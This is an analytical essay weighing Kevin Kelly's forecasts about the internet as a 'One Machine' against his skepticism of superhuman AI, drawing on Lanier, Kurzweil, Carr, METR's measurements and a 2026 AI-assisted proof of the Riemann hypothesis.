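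Psychologists have tested his forecast about memory more directly. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in 2011 as *Google Effects on Memory*. In the first, people were slower to name the color of words such as "Google" after hard questions, which suggested that such questions make people think of computers. In another, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In yet another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

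That first result did not replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people for a 2018 study of 21 social science findings. The saving result has held up better, but in 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to keep it.

So people seem to make less effort to remember what they expect to find again, which supports Kelly's remark about searching for a fact a second or third time. But the experiments used trivia and lasted less than an hour, so they don't test his much stronger claim that by 2015 many people cut off from the Machine would feel as if they'd had a lobotomy.

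### How smart is a crowd?

In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006), a computer scientist and friend of Kelly's, worried about the growing belief that a collective is wiser than its members and should therefore have final authority. He considered Wikipedia a reasonable experiment, though he complained that his own entry called him a film director because he had made one short film. Whenever someone corrected the entry, someone else changed it back within a day.

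Lanier criticized sites such as popurls, which collected the output of other sites that had themselves collected links from elsewhere. Kelly had recommended it as the best way to "watch the hive mind". When Lanier looked on 27 May 2006, newspapers were leading with a serious earthquake in Java, but popurls gave at least as much prominence to a student who had set an ice cream-eating record. Lanier thought the internet's value lay in the people it connected, and that treating it as "an entity that has something to say" devalued them. He also thought people would lower their own standards to make the entity look clever.

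Lanier did not think crowds were always stupid. If a class guesses how many jellybeans are in a jar, the average is usually very close. He proposed that a collective is likely to be smart under three conditions:

- it does not define its own questions;
- a simple result, such as a single number, shows how good an answer is;
- the information it works from passes through a quality control mechanism that relies heavily on individuals.

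If any one of these is missing, he wrote, the collective becomes unreliable or worse.

Wikipedia fails the rule's first two conditions because its volunteers choose their own subjects and no single number shows whether an article is good. Under the rule, it should have done badly in Nature's comparison, but it didn't. Either the rule is too strict or the third condition matters more than the other two.

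Edge, the online forum that had published Jaron Lanier's essay, collected Kelly's reply with a dozen others in *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay* (2006). Kelly said Wikipedia was not a pure hive mind, because it had an elite at its center and far more deliberate management than most people realized. Clay Shirky, who teaches at New York University and introduced the replies, also described a small group that sets and enforces editorial policy. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said its articles were the work of individuals using their own judgment.

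Kelly explained the elite as a way to save time. Evolution works without a designer, but it selects only through death, which conveys a single bit of information, so it takes millions of years. People want results sooner, so they add control from the top. Kelly concluded that a hive mind will always go further than seems possible but will never reach the goal by itself.

He expanded this in 2008 in *The Bottom is Not Enough*, a post on The Technium. In the early 1990s Howard Rheingold, whom Wired had hired to run its website, had argued that a site could do without editors. Kelly, who considers himself an editor first and an author second, disagreed. Wikipedia later shocked him by seeming to prove Rheingold right, until he looked at how it worked. Wales, for example, banned vandals on the advice of trusted editors instead of waiting for the community to evolve a perfect rule against them.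 Kelly compared expertise to vitamins, which a large body needs only in trace amounts and which are toxic in excess. He expected lasting systems to be hybrids, with a broad base of user-made material and a small amount of leadership on top.

Kelly also predicted that within 50 years a significant portion of Wikipedia's articles would have controlled edits, peer review and similar checks. This looks like one of his safer forecasts. In 2008 the German Wikipedia began holding back new edits from most readers until an experienced user had looked at them. Kelly also saw a hint of the future in Citizendium, an encyclopedia that gave experts more authority, but it never attracted enough writers.

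Kelly and Lanier mostly agree on how to run a website. Lanier wants more control by individuals than Kelly's vitamin comparison suggests, but both reject leaving it to the crowd alone. Kelly's reply is about quality, but Lanier was also asking who should get the credit. Kelly didn't answer that, and at the end of his 2007 talk he was still telling people to "let the One read it".

Kelly and Carr addressed the issue more directly in a 2010 online debate for the PBS program Frontline. Carr argued that only individuals have ideas, not crowds. Kelly replied that members of a scriptwriting team often can't say whose idea something was. He added that no single neuron has ideas, so if a collection of neurons can have one, it is odd to rule out a collection of people. In *Nick Carr responds to Kevin Kelly*, Carr (2010) asked for examples of useful things that began with a big internet crowd rather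 than with one or a few people.

That was the right question, because the neuron argument shows that a group could have an idea in principle, but a team of scriptwriters is a few people who know one another, which is very different from a billion strangers clicking on links. Kelly used the Rolling Stones as an example of a quality that belongs to the group, but granted that five other musicians would not have produced it.

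### The remaining deadlines

Kelly wrote that by 2015 desktop operating systems would be "largely irrelevant" and the Web would be the only operating system "worth coding for". The first prediction was exaggerated but partly right. Much office work moved into the browser, and from 2011 shops sold Chromebooks, laptops that do most of their work online and closely resemble the cloudbook he described in his 2007 talk. But companies still ran on Windows, as the CrowdStrike failure showed in 2024. The second prediction was wrong. Phones brought two new operating systems, Apple's iOS and Google's Android, and by 2015 developers had written more than a million apps for each.

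The 5,000 days of Kelly's talk ended in about August 2021. By industry counts, more than ten billion objects were connected that year, including cars, speakers, meters and doorbells. But Kelly had forecast a connection in every manufactured object, and most shoes still had no chip. He also forecast that the physical airplane seat would itself become part of the Web, but it would be unfair to count this as a miss because, according to the transcript at Wild Culture, he placed that stage beyond the 5,000 days.

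The linked data Kelly predicted did arrive for public facts. From 2012, Google's Knowledge Graph could identify Pacifica as a town, but Google held the data in its own database, while Kelly had imagined it spread across the open Web.

Kelly had wanted to bring his friends with him from one service to another. Since 2018, European law has given people a right to move their data between services, but a file of old posts does not bring their friends along. Facebook had come closer years earlier by letting outside apps read a user's list of friends and much of what those friends had posted. About 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, which gathered data through them on as many as 87 million people. Much of this data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, causing a scandal in 2018. By then Facebook had already limited apps to seeing only friends who also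 used the same app, so Kelly would still have had to enter most of his friends again.

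## Does the planetary machine fit Kelly's doubts about superhuman AI?

Ten years after forecasting that one machine would exceed the processing power of all humanity by 2040, Kelly called superhuman AI a myth. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, Kelly (2017) compared the people who expect it to islanders in Micronesia who were still waiting decades after the Second World War for military aircraft to return with more cargo. He has held versions of both positions for most of his career, though they look incompatible.

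### What he doubted

Kelly's main objection was that intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so he thought "smarter than humans" had no meaning. He also denied that people have general-purpose minds or that machines would have them, because a design that does everything does nothing as well as a specialist. He thought that only something like human tissue could think like a human at human speed, and that building such tissue would cost far more than having a child. He saw no reason to think any dimension of intelligence was infinite, and he argued that progress depends on much more than intelligence.

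He had worked out this last objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on The Technium. Thinkism is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve most problems. Kelly was answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had popularized the singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Kelly imagined people recognizing a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Cells work at their own pace, so an experiment on aging takes months or years however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

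In that 2008 post, Kelly played down the effects of a superhuman AI, but his own candidate for that AI was the One Machine. He wrote that nothing seemed to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, and that it could well arrive before 2045. He bet that it would come from Google, by which he meant that it would emerge "as the World Wide Computer on the internet".

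### Older than the One Machine

Both ideas go back further. In *Out of Control*, excerpted in Elon University's database of old predictions about the internet, Kelly described a "global mind" made of telephones, human brains and more. Its human parts would never know what it was thinking. At a Stanford conference in April 2000, in a talk he later posted as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he said that AIs would be closer to "artificial aliens" than to artificial humans, and that there were two million other possible species of intelligence. He also said that nobody in the room felt threatened by a calculator, though it was better at arithmetic than any of them. He repeated the comparisons to aliens and calculators in 2017.

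Kelly's first long attack on the singularity, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, followed within nine months of the 2005 Wired essay. He argued that an exponential curve has no special point. If something keeps doubling, the latest doubling always dwarfs what came before, so a chart drawn in any year seems to take off in that year. He also doubted that people were clever enough to start a chain of self-improving minds. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but can't build a mind smarter than its own, and people might have the same limit. He added the argument of *Thinkism*, without using that term, that superintelligence alone might not overcome death quickly.

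In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the curve is smooth but said that its consequences vary along it. When the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes looked identical on the chart but changed far more.

Kurzweil made the stronger argument in this exchange, and Kelly soon relied on the same reasoning. His 2007 forecast that the Machine would overtake humanity is about a threshold on an exponential curve. Kelly was also inconsistent about how to compare machines with brains. In 2005 he cited Kurzweil's calculated threshold for potential intelligence, 20 petahertz, and said the Machine had already passed it. In 2006 he called Kurzweil's comparison of neurons with transistors "very crude", but in 2007 he made a cruder comparison himself. Kurzweil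 had at least estimated how much computing would be needed to reproduce what regions of the brain do, between 100 trillion and 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and he treated the software as a separate problem.

### Where the ideas meet and where they clash

In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) came close to joining the planetary machine with his doubts about superhuman AI. He wanted an AI that was cheap, present wherever electricity goes, and "need not be superhuman, or even humanlike at all". It would combine human learning with fast digital memory. People would use it for tax returns and vending machines as well as research, but at first they wouldn't recognize it as intelligence because it would have no body or particular location. Almost all of this fits his 2017 essay, which predicted "a galaxy of finite intelligences" that would work with people and think in unfamiliar ways.

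Kelly's planetary machine conflicts with his doubts about superhuman AI over how to measure minds. Saying that a network equals one human brain, and will one day equal 6 billion, puts minds on a single scale. In 2005 Kelly judged the Web "comparable in complexity to a human brain", but in 2017 he wrote that science had no good way to tell whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. He could answer that he was only ever measuring hardware. He made that distinction in his 2014 talk, where he repeated the 2040 forecast as a mechanical count of parts and added that a very large machine need not be smart.

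Kelly also complained in 2017 that only the inputs to AI, the resources people devoted to it, were growing exponentially, not its output. This criticism also fairly applies to his own forecast for 2040, which extrapolated chips and links but did not measure what the machine could do.

The conflict between one mind and many is smaller than it looks. The Technium's copy of the 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, includes a list of 26 kinds of mind that might be superior to the human kind in some way. One is "a global supermind composed of millions of dumb minds in concert", and another is a hive of smart minds that don't know they are a hive. So the planetary mind was still there, but as one species among many. (Kelly also listed "a general problem-solving mind", although he had just argued that no AI would be general purpose.)

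His argument about specialists leaves a bigger gap, because a trade-off between skills may rule out a superhuman individual without ruling out a superhuman network. Kelly pointed out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. But the One Machine connects the whole class into one computer. If a chess program, a search engine and a translator are parts of a computer that sends each question to the right part, that computer doesn't have to trade one skill against another. It could beat people at anything that one of its parts does better than they do.

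### Did Kelly change his mind?

The dates don't fit a simple change of mind, since Kelly voiced doubts about superhuman AI both before and after the 2005 essay and was writing about both subjects in 2008. Mostly he was answering different questions. He asked what happens when everything is connected when he wrote about the One Machine, and whether self-improving AI will take over and quickly solve everything in *The AI Cargo Cult*. Someone can expect everything to be connected without expecting AI to do that.

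Kelly made this distinction himself in the 2014 talk. He described a "strong" singularity, Kurzweil's version, in which one supermachine builds a faster one, and a "weak" version, in which something happens at a larger scale that the people inside it can't picture. Kelly thought that AI would arise at the level of the superorganism, and that it would be "super" because it worked at a different level, not because it was better than people. It might, for example, have thoughts so slow and widely spread that nobody could detect them. All this would happen within the "holos", his name for technology, people and nature together.

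In his book *The Inevitable* (2016), Kelly called the weaker version a soft singularity and judged it more likely. He told Newsweek that it resembled the invention of language, because nobody could have foreseen what the world would be like afterward. This time the change would come from connecting 7 billion people around the world with 7 trillion machines and AIs.

The soft singularity makes the two positions compatible, but it is hard to test because it involves thoughts that nobody can detect. When Stewart Brand, his host in 2014, asked what evidence would show there was no superorganism, Kelly admitted that he didn't have a very good answer. He suggested predicting that a million people would converge on one place in a flash crowd within ten years, then wondered whether that would convince anybody.

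Kelly changed his mind on some points. In 2008 he thought the One Machine was already becoming smart, the third of his four levels. By 2014 he placed it just above the first level and called it a "planet-sized mushroom" with perhaps some autonomy. In *Thinkism* he considered a smarter-than-human machine probable, but by 2017 he thought the phrase was meaningless. He still allowed that the chance of some kind of singularity was greater than zero.

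Kelly's views changed most on ownership. In the 2007 talk he asked users to be totally transparent and hardly mentioned who would own what they disclosed. In 2010 he described a loop in which a web AI gets smarter as more people use it, and more people use it as it gets smarter. This delighted him, and he hoped the result would be free. In his 2025 post *Public Intelligence*, he described the same loop but warned that it pushes AI toward "a near monopoly, and probably a corporate monopoly".

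His remedy is a shared public AI, which he imagines fifty years from now. It would consist of billions of local AIs, and any AI could join without permission, much as any network can join the internet. It would take in readings from farm sensors and satellites, and would route hard and easy questions differently. Kelly compares it to a rainforest with thousands of species, though to its users it would look like "a single entity". This is recognizably the One Machine, containing the many minds of the 2017 essay, and it reconciles the two ideas better than the soft singularity does. But Kelly concedes that nothing like it exists, and that it would need several technical breakthroughs, which he lists, and a new legal framework.

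In other recent statements, Kelly has stressed that there are many AIs. Peter Leyden, a journalist who once worked for him at Wired, interviewed him in 2025. In *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, Leyden writes that Kelly wanted to talk about "AIs plural" and compared them with the machines of the industrial age, saying, "There's not this one machine." His point was that different AIs will need different rules and financing. A planetary network could still contain all of them, so the remark need not be a retraction of the name "One Machine", which he introduced in 2007.

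On 12 October 2026 Kelly published a post, "Swarm Intelligence". RSS Parrot's automated feed, *The Technium*, relayed the opening, which describes a world fifty years ahead in which most AI is invisible. He thinks this is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". This view is no longer unusual. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also reject the idea of a single titanic mind and expect the growth of machine intelligence to be "plural, social" and deeply entangled with what came before it.

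### The forecast credited to Danny Hillis

Kelly also wrote in the 2005 essay that Danny Hillis now believed the first real AI would emerge from the global Machine, not from a stand-alone supercomputer such as IBM's proposed Blue Brain. Hillis, a computer scientist who had designed supercomputers with many processors working at once, had said he wanted to build an AI "that would be proud of me". Kelly repeated Hillis's forecast as his own in 2010, and in 2014 he added that AI would not come from a "standalone company" either.

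In fact, companies built it in data centers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network with billions of random numerical settings. It repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the errors. This training takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, which exchange results so often that developers normally put them close together and join them with very fast links. Developers then train the model further on people's examples and ratings, and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

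OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Hillis was right that Blue Brain would not have been enough. At its planned 23 trillion operations a second, the roughly 314 sextillion operations in GPT-3's training would have taken more than 400 years. But the cluster that OpenAI used was the same general kind of machine, only much larger. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model over the ordinary internet, using computers on three continents, but that model had 10 billion settings, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 four years earlier.

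The forecast was much more accurate about what the machines learned from. Most of GPT-3's training text came from the Web. For the previous model, GPT-2, OpenAI collected about 8 million pages by following links posted on Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. The people posting and voting weren't trying to train anything. This closely matches what Kelly had said about Flickr users who label their pictures, except that a company collected the links and did the training.

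Kelly's example from 2014 has the same division of labor. He was impressed that a Google system had learned to recognize cats from YouTube stills without anyone telling it about cats. The public uploaded the videos, but Google ran the training on 1,000 of its own computers.

Kelly was also right that an AI cut off from the Web couldn't have learned as much, but an AI didn't have to stay connected after it was trained. A finished model does not learn from each click, because its settings normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. Anyone who downloads a model small enough for a laptop can run it offline.

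Lanier considers the human contribution the most important fact about these systems. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he described them as a form of social collaboration. He compared a language model to a Wikipedia with far more material, mashed together using statistics. He supported "data dignity", which would trace an output to the people whose work influenced it most, so that they could be credited and sometimes paid.

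Lanier and Kelly nearly agree about what AI is made from, but they want different things done about it. Kelly would train his public AI on every book and document in the world, and he complained in 2025 that "archaic legal reasons" had kept out much of the best material. Those reasons presumably include copyright, which many of the people Lanier worries about rely on to earn a living. Lanier's description is less complete than it was in 2023, because models now learn more from attempting problems and having a computer check the results.

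### Better on every side

Soon after the 2017 essay came out, the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a reply. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, because a machine can outperform people without being humanlike or unlimited. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and several other skills, and every major-league center fielder is far better at it than the reply's author because he is better at every one of those skills. In the same way, one mind can be smarter than another by being better in every dimension of intelligence. If intelligence does have many dimensions, machines will pass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

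This answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Even if some minds can't be ranked against each other, it doesn't follow that none can. A commenter on the post objected that a center fielder's skills are much easier to list and measure than a mind's. That is true, but people rarely need a full list to compare minds. They call themselves smarter than squirrels even though squirrels are better at keeping track of buried acorns.

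By late 2026 several of the 2017 doubts looked weak. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write letters and computer programs, so its part in the proof is hard to reconcile with Kelly's view that a mind that does everything can't do any of it very well. Kelly had also asked in 2017 what evidence there was "that the limit is not us", and the proof provides some in mathematics.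 Alpöge did guide the approach most of the way, which is the kind of partnership Kelly expected. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In 2017, Kelly looked for evidence that AI's abilities were doubling at a regular interval and found none. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published such evidence in 2025. It rated software tasks by how long they take skilled people, and found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about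 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. These findings contradict Kelly's claim that only the inputs are growing exponentially, though they cover particular kinds of work and so leave room for his claim that intelligence has no single scale.

Kelly's argument about slow experiments has held up better. The Riemann proof isn't evidence against it, because mathematicians don't need slow experiments such as growing cells. METR's finding is more relevant, but nothing in its assessment contradicts Kelly's claim that inventing new kinds of minds takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence. However, most AI experiments run on computers, and a company with more chips can run more of them at once. Slow experiments are therefore least of an obstacle in AI research itself, where any runaway improvement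 would have to begin.

In biology they are a much greater obstacle. Kelly's 2008 post mocked a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. When Kelly reposted *Thinkism* on Substack, a reader objected that experimenting on a good enough model of the world is a kind of thinking. AlphaFold partly supports this objection, since it spares biologists many experiments.

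Kelly had answered a similar objection in 2017 by saying that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out. That is true but not much of a limitation, because astronomers leave out almost everything about the moon and still predict eclipses decades ahead. His stronger point was that somebody has to test the model against reality, and the test can go no faster than reality does. If an AI designs a drug in a day, doctors still have to wait five years to find out whether patients are healthy five years later.
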